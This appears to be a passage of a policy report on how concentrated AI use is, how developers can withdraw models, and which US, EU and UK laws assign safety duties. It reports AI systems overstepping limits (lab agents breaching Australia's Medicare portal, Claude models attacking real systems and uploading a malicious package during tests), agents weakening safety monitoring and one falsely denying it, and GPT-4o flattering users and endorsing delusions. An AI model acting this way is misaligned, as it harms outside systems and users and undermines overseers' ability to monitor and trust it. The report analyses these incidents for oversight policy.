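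*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual use. It analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

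Some of this comes from the applicants' scores and not from the algorithms, because pymetrics normally reuses a person's game results for 330 days. The records also don't show which rejections were mistakes. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large firms, and found that the firms' rejections looked independent of one another. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed an ordinary reason for firms to agree.

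When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, no applicant was rejected by all of them. Even the least successful applicant got a positive recommendation from 52 models, though those might be for jobs in another country or line of work.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. Once the top-ranked candidates have taken jobs, the remaining firms move down the list, so a candidate one firm rejected may be the next firm's first choice. Kim and colleagues' simulation offers some support. When every firm had one post to fill and all used the same model, the people who found jobs were more likely to get the ones they wanted. But the argument works only if firms keep moving down the list. In Bommasani and colleagues' analysis, an applicant needed a score of at least 0.5 for a positive recommendation,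 so someone who scored 0.45 would not get one, however many better candidates had already found work.

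## Usage and release records: who gets general-purpose AI first, and who can withdraw it

A shared mistake can affect more people when more of them use the same few models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that the company's products reach more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses. This is OpenAI's own count, and it may include someone with two accounts twice. CTV News notes that the billion covers the coding tool Codex and an office product, ChatGPT Work, as well as the chatbot.

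An outside survey suggests a similar scale of use, at least in the United States. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. About half had used at least one. ChatGPT was the most used, by 31% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini (21%) and Microsoft's Copilot (11%). Most of this use was light. Only 16% of users used AI nearly every day, and 62% gave it one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day.

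Some of these people had little choice about using AI, because a company added it to a product they already had. Of those who had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary Google search results. Of Meta AI's users, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram or another of the company's apps. A few companies can therefore decide when millions of individuals start using a system.

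### At home first, then at work

In 2025 OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming studied 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. Work's share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that the balance between work and non-work use was still in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

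These figures leave out accounts that employers buy. The newest data, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, run to September 2026 but also cover only plans that individuals generally manage, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. If a company moves a thousand employees who use AI heavily for work from personal accounts to a business plan, the work share in the data falls, even though they are doing the same work.

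Use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot looks more work-oriented. Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. If all other conversations were for work, work's share stayed at 46%.

According to a later report by Anthropic (2026), by the spring personal use made up about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations across the chatbot and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. But Claude's users are unusual. Only 3% of adults in the Ipsos survey had used Claude in the past week, and people in computing and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of its use, compared with 4% of American employment.

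Data on firms suggest a much slower start. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%. (The Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about "any business function", so older figures aren't comparable.)

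*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by the size of their workforce. The first figure counts a two-person bakery and a supermarket chain as one firm each.

Workers report more AI use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Firms that reported using AI employ only 32% of workers, so even if all those employees used it, about 9% of workers would have to be using it at firms that reported none. The real share could be considerably higher, because many employees of AI-using firms don't use it, or lower, because the surveys define AI use differently and the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks.

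Employers have been catching up. Gallup found that 37% of employees in the third quarter of 2025 said their organisation had implemented AI, and 23% didn't know. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that by August 2026, 49% said their organisation had implemented it, and 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year. Gallup's random sampling of the population makes its survey more reliable than most workplace surveys, but it still depends on employees knowing whether their employer has implemented AI.

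OpenAI describes the same order in *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026), writing that people "ported it from their personal lives into their jobs". The company has an interest in saying so, since it sells to both individuals and employers, but the surveys support it. Chatbots have spread mainly through individual users. Copilot is a partial exception. In the Ipsos survey, 10% of adults had a Copilot subscription through an employer or school, twice as many as paid for their own.

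### Tools the employer didn't choose

Ipsos also asked people where they got the AI they used. Of the 373 respondents who used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, half had used only their own subscription or no subscription, 33% had used a service their employer provided, and 11% had used both. So about 61% had done some of their work with a tool their employer didn't supply. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by five percentage points.

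Many employers have no rules against using personal accounts or don't mind it, but breaking the rules is also common. Almost half of the employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use, according to Melbourne Business School. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of the 6,000 employees of large organisations surveyed by Lenovo were using AI outside their IT department's control. Lenovo sells computers and IT services to companies, so it profits when they worry about this, but the Melbourne survey is independent evidence that the problem is real. Employees may also under-report a habit that could get them into trouble.

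A hospital clerk might use a personal ChatGPT account to summarise patients' letters. The hospital would be responsible for the summaries without knowing that AI wrote them. OpenAI would have the conversations but may not know that a hospital relies on them, because they come from a consumer account. If the model started leaving out drug allergies, OpenAI could fix it but couldn't tell the hospital which existing summaries to check for patients already affected.

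The company records and surveys include little about people who run open-weight models on their own computers, or about the AI agents that labs run for themselves. Only 9% of AI users in the Ipsos survey had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Friar writes that, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Ordinary people did get chatbots early, as Karpathy said, but the labs appear to be well ahead of the public in using agents, which can do more damage than chatbots when left unattended.

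### Who can see a model and who can withdraw it

A developer's powers over a model depend on how it releases it.

| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted public service | Almost anyone with an account | Activity on its own servers | The model, for every user |
| Restricted release | Organisations it has approved | The same, and which organisation each customer is | The model, or one customer's access |
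| Open-weight release | Anyone with the files and a suitable computer | Only the copies it hosts itself | Only the copies it hosts itself |
| The lab's own agents | The lab's staff | Whatever it chooses to log | Every copy |

The first row applies when the developer is also the provider. A developer that licenses the model to another host has to rely on that host to supply the records and to shut the model off.

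### A flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions.

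OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28. By the next day, free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to get it within hours, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted about four days, and hundreds of millions of people didn't have to do anything to get the fix, which made it faster and more complete than all but a few product recalls.

OpenAI did much worse at noticing the fault. It had tested the update, and a small trial suggested users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It reconsidered after users complained in public, by which time it had three days of conversations on its own servers in which the model flattered people.

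OpenAI concluded that part of the problem was that its training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like flattery, so a company that watches for unhappy users will tend to miss a model that tells them what they want to hear. The complaints came from people who could tell that something was wrong, and someone whose chatbot had just endorsed a delusion would be among the least likely to report it.

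Because OpenAI hosts its chatbot, it could give every user the flattering version overnight and later remove the fault for everyone. The Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator who pointed out that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back". That is true, but people running their own copy would have kept the old version until they decided to replace it.

### When users don't want a model withdrawn

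OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but subscribers protested so strongly that it brought GPT-4o back for them. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

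With a user base of this size, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. TechRadar (2026) described renewed anger at the decision. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), and the petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to release the model as open source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building substitutes.

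OpenAI gave low usage, not safety, as its reason for retiring the model. At first it kept the model available to software developers, which it presumably wouldn't have done if it considered the model dangerous. A small share of users had delayed the retirement by six months. They could cancel their paid subscriptions, and some were emotionally attached to the model. They had also grown fond of the same product and could find one another online, which probably made them a stronger lobby than Olson would expect scattered users to be. If a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a popular chatbot because it harmed a minority of its users, many of the others would probably fight the order.

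If OpenAI had done what the petition asked, the people who loved GPT-4o could have kept it permanently, but nobody could have withdrawn it, even after discovering a problem much worse than flattery.

### Fifty approved customers

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its Project Glasswing programme instead gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them, and to share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

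This arrangement is the closest example of the fleet path in general-purpose AI. Anthropic knows who every customer is, and each customer has security staff and would be harmed by losing access. If one customer misused the model, Anthropic could withdraw its access without affecting the others.

The decision also attracted criticism. A private company was choosing whose software to protect first, and it had chosen mostly large American organisations. A small hospital or a foreign government had to hope that the approved companies would find and fix the flaws in the programs it used. Some sceptics suspected that "too dangerous to release" was good marketing, and most of them had no way to test the claim. (Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did test the model, so outsiders weren't entirely dependent on Anthropic.)

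Even a short list of customers doesn't identify everyone who uses the model. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Each approved organisation may have thousands of employees and its own contractors, so the provider also depends on their security.

A restricted release can protect people only until another developer publishes a comparable model. It gives defenders time to fix their systems first, but that helps only if they install patches faster than the hospitals hit by WannaCry did.

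### Files that nobody can call back

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, as a model anyone can download. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), by The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Many businesses would accept a weaker model at that price.

Amazon, like any developer of an open-weight model, can't track or recall the copies that people have downloaded. Counting downloads wouldn't help much, because one company may download the files once and serve a million customers, while a hobbyist may download them five times and then stop using the model. People can also retrain their copies, remove the safeguards and share the result under another name.

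Ergo is too new to have needed a recall, but an earlier model was recalled. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the files and soon put them back online, 404 Media reported. Nobody showed that the model was dangerous, so this did little harm. Microsoft reacted faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but its recall achieved much less because other people could still share their copies.

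Withdrawing a model after its weights are released may be easier if the model is very large. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 500 gigabytes, while a good home computer might have 64 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go through a company that runs it for them, and that company can keep records and switch it off. A regulator who persuaded the ten biggest hosts to drop a faulty model might end access for most of its users. That wouldn't stop a determined criminal, who can rent servers and run a private copy, and it wouldn't work for models small enough to run on a laptop.

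Besides allowing outside scrutiny, open weights are useful because no one controls them centrally. A customer can switch hosts without changing models, so it doesn't depend on any single supplier for price or access. A hospital that has spent six months checking a model on its own records can keep the version it checked. With a hosted model, the provider might replace that version over a weekend, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

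The strength of this argument depends on what people do with the freedom. A hospital with good engineers can freeze a model, test each new version and install it when ready. A small business may forget to update its model for three years. Both avoid the provider's bad updates, but the small business also misses the improvements.

### When the lab is its own customer

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's own agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), by Information Age, reports that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

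OpenAI had developed the agent and was running it, so there was no customer to complain and no update for outsiders to notice. The government could in principle have spotted the intrusion in its portal's records, but those wouldn't necessarily have identified the intruder. Without a report from OpenAI, officials might have gone on treating it as an ordinary hack, if they had noticed it at all.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. That is more than the law has usually made software companies disclose, and it would be unfair to hold the disclosure against OpenAI. But the count covers only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and outsiders don't know how many it found in total.

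*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

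Anyone could have seen the malicious package. An outsider who found it would have known that somebody was attacking the repository's users, but would have had little reason to suspect a safety test at an AI lab. A regulator would have needed to know this to make other labs check their own test systems. A warning to other labs would have been useful, because Google and Meta have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

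Such an incident can also come out in other ways. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving an Anthropic model, which suggests that giving outsiders access before release can produce evidence from outside the company. Victims can investigate, employees can talk, and another agency may know something, as in the Cruise case. A lab's agents work on private servers, where no passers-by can witness an incident, so a legal duty to report promptly matters more for them than for robotaxis.

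Even an operator may not see everything its own AI agents do. In October 2026, ABC News reported on two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI caught both cases, but an operator can rely less on a log when the system being monitored can change what is recorded.

A lab can stop its own agents faster than anyone can recall a product, because no customers depend on them. But it may still be reluctant to do so. By Friar's measure, agents supplied 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays in OpenAI's research organisation, or about 76%. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but a lab that paused its agents for a month would fall behind rivals that didn't, and the people who decide whether to pause would bear that setback themselves.

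### Does hosting matter more than the number of users?

The number of users clearly isn't what makes a model hard to withdraw. OpenAI withdrew an update from hundreds of millions of people in about four days, whereas Microsoft couldn't recover a smaller release that had been public for about one day. Anthropic could also cut off fifty organisations by much the same means as OpenAI could cut off a billion people.

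The most concentrated systems are the hardest for outsiders to monitor, even though they are the easiest to switch off. Hosting lets the provider see a great deal, but each of these cases suggests that the provider may not recognise a fault or may take months to tell anyone. Wide public use can help expose faults. GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days because so many people were talking to it and could compare their experiences. Far fewer people can notice a similar fault in a model that only approved companies may use, and almost nobody outside a lab can notice one in its internal agents.

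The number of users also determines how much harm a fault does before anyone removes it. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If all of them had the flattering version for four days, their total exposure was 2 billion person-days. An open-weight model with the same fault and a million regular users who never replaced it would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach the same total.

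A popular hosted service can do as much harm in three or four days as a moderately popular open-weight model does over its useful life. Withdrawing a faulty model quickly helps, but catching the fault before release would help more. A small trial would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file. OpenAI did try its update on a small group first, but the trial didn't stop the release, apparently because the people in it liked being flattered.

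## Legal texts: which safety duties fall on operators and which reach individuals

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but it probably didn't require a report. The law, SB 53, took effect that January. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) recognises only four kinds of incident:

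- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this injures or kills someone.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
- A catastrophe happens, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

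A data breach with minor direct effects doesn't seem to fit any of these. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring comes closer, but OpenAI could argue that the incident didn't make a catastrophe more likely.

Even when an incident must be reported, the people it affects might not learn of it, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share such reports with each other through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

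### Three state laws for the largest developers

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A single high-end AI chip of the kind labs used in 2024 would need about 8,000 years to do that many, so hobbyists will not reach the threshold. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

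Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Officials therefore learn something about the agents a lab uses internally, but only what the lab reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same two thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a statement of their identity and contact details before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The maximum is now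 $1 million for a first violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, and $3 million for later violations.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report. California's bill originally required audits too, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

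Without audits, California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Members of the public can't easily enforce the New York and Illinois laws, which expressly bar private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini.

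SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a model. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts it with a bill, vetoed by California's governor in 2024, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Even that requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it wouldn't have applied to a model downloaded to a home computer.

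Supporters of these laws reasonably answer that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, and collecting evidence early is a sensible response. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. But somebody has to examine that evidence, and New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law.

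### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Nobody can have broken the New York or Illinois laws yet. California has taken OpenAI to court, though not clearly under SB 53.

California was already investigating an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, when it subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the complaint attributes the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

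Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance and deception were grounds for lawsuits long before any AI law existed, so the case isn't good evidence that SB 53 works. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, it supports the worry that a company can control what outsiders learn about its failures. California knew whom to ask and had the legal power to demand answers, but after about six weeks it still believed it didn't have them. If thousands of anonymous people had been running open-weight models instead, the state would have had nobody to subpoena.

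### Powerful models below the thresholds

The table shows how SB 53 treats developers and operators outside the group it was written for.

| Who | Duties under SB 53 | Civil penalty for ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| A company with over $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the line | All of them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue that trains a similar model | Publish a basic report at release, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | None |
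| A company that trains a model just below the line | None | None |
| A company that only hosts somebody else's model | None | None |
| A person who downloads a model and removes its safeguards | None | None |

The start-up has duties under the law, but only large developers face its civil penalties. New York's original text would have treated the start-up as large. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that text counted developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Legislators replaced this test with the revenue test, which is easier to check but gives a regulator much less information about what a company can build.

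The person in the last row is not covered because the law counts only the computing that a developer has used itself, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original model.

A developer can also get close to a leading model's abilities by training a smaller one on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. New York's original text covered some distilled models if they cost more than $5 million to train. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions only the 10²⁶ threshold in its definition of a frontier model under the finished law.

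A fixed computing threshold also covers fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same abilities, after about two years they could match a model at the threshold with roughly a tenth of the computing. California's legislature recognized in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

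It can be hard to tell which current models are above SB 53's computing threshold, because the law doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used and outsiders have to estimate it. Brookings wrote that no current model was above the threshold, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above it. Carnegie is probably right, since Brookings also counted five to eight covered companies, which would make little sense if no model were above the threshold.

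### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act reaches many more organisations because it also puts duties on deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally. A shop with ten employees that uses AI to rank job applicants is a deployer of a high-risk system. The shop will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee the system. If the shop has reason to think the system is dangerous, it will have to stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

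Someone who asks an AI which babysitter to hire presumably has none of a deployer's duties, such as keeping logs or reporting faults, since personal use doesn't make anyone a deployer. The exemption also covers personal use of a downloaded model, though other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. It makes sense for most home users, and officials could hardly inspect millions of homes.

Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider with duties of their own. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Removing a model's safeguards would take far less computing than that.

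Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the model's weights.

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act includes powers to stop a system. National authorities can order an unsafe AI system off the market, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawing a system as preventing further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from deployers or disabling it. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw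 it but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, a year after the duties did. The high-risk rules, which reach furthest beyond the big developers and include those for the shop with ten employees, were due to start applying that same month. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May to delay them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That agreement still needed formal adoption in July.

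### Permits for self-driving cars

California's permits for driverless cars have the strongest enforcement record of the rules described here. The company that supplies the driving technology needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test it with a safety driver, to test it without one, and to deploy it. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The department can immediately suspend or restrict a permit if the cars are unsafe, and has done so, most recently with its freeway order against Waymo.

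Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Before that, they had no one to ticket. Emergency officials can now also direct a company to keep its fleet out of an area. This might have helped during the San Francisco blackout if Waymo's remote staff could have moved the cars.

California's permit system for self-driving cars doesn't depend on fleets. In 2023, the state gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for Drive Pilot, a feature that let privately owned cars drive themselves in slow highway traffic while the person behind the wheel stayed ready to take over. The permit limited Drive Pilot to certain highways, daylight and speeds of up to 40 miles per hour. The state could thus control where private owners used the feature by regulating the manufacturer. Tesla has not needed such a permit for Full Self-Driving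 because the driver must supervise it at all times and remains legally responsible.

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that when a car has no human driver, its operator and developer bear total responsibility for its safe operation. He thinks blame for a crash is harder to assign when a car drives itself but sometimes needs a person to take over, and he would keep such systems to a minimum.

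Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets detailed duties for both kinds of car. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how it drives. If no one in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The government can fine these companies, or suspend the authorisation or licence. Withholding safety information from regulators can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This seems designed to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete reporting.

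In Britain, a private owner who sits in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they can't be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light, but they must take over when the car signals them to, and they remain responsible for insurance and for keeping the car roadworthy. An owner who wants the car to drive with nobody in charge will need a licensed operator. Truslow and Higgins predict that private driverless cars will depend on a company, and British law comes close to requiring this.

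Owners can also be responsible for updates. An earlier British law, from 2018, lets an insurer limit what it pays an owner who failed to install a software update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. If the crash hurt somebody else, the insurer must still pay the victim but may recover the money from the owner. This is a rare example of a law that makes an individual pay for leaving an automated system unpatched.

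Most of the British system has not yet taken effect. The government planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from 2026. Britain therefore has no suspension comparable to California's orders against Cruise and Waymo.

### Suppliers that banks share

The laws above mostly regulate one company's product at a time, but Britain's regime for critical third parties addresses failures that affect many firms at once. Since 2023, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Although it isn't a bank, a designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to financial regulators.

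As a last resort, regulators can forbid a designated supplier to serve financial firms. That power is poorly suited to an emergency, because cutting off a supplier that half the banks rely on would cause the disruption the regime is supposed to prevent. A threat to block new contracts would be more credible.

In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers. By then the expectation was more than a year old, and banks had continued to adopt AI. The EU has moved faster with a similar law. In November 2025 its financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

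Designation might not help much with bad advice. Shelby points out that British rules require a financial firm to set the longest disruption to a service that it could tolerate. A credit model that gradually becomes less accurate causes no such disruption, because it still answers every application on time. To catch the problem, firms would have to measure whether the answers are right and decide in advance how many wrong ones count as a failure.

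### Do these laws protect big companies from competition?

One objection to safety rules written for large firms is that they can entrench those firms, since, as Peltzman noted, large firms bear the cost of regulation more easily. Suppose that publishing plans, filing reports and hiring auditors cost an AI developer $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. If both had to pay, the rule could remove the large company's future competitors.

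The laws spare small companies. In California, the Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid burdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. The Safe Rental Car Act similarly exempts companies with fewer than 35 cars.

The reply mostly answers this version of the objection, because a start-up that earns $10 million pays nothing for the plans or audits required of large developers. It is weaker for a company just above the threshold, which would pay 1% of its revenue in this example and compete with companies that pay far less. Small developers may still face some of the same demands if their business customers come to expect an outside audit.

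The politics don't suggest that big companies designed SB 53 to keep out rivals, either. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it. Industry pressure seems to have weakened the bill instead, which is also a form of influence that capture theory would predict. (Only California's law has been in force long enough to affect anyone, and eleven months is too short to see whether it has changed who competes.)

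Exempting small companies has a drawback for safety. When California raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, it spared the companies in between the expense of the strictest duties, but it also gave up the power to penalise them for hiding an incident, however capable their models are.
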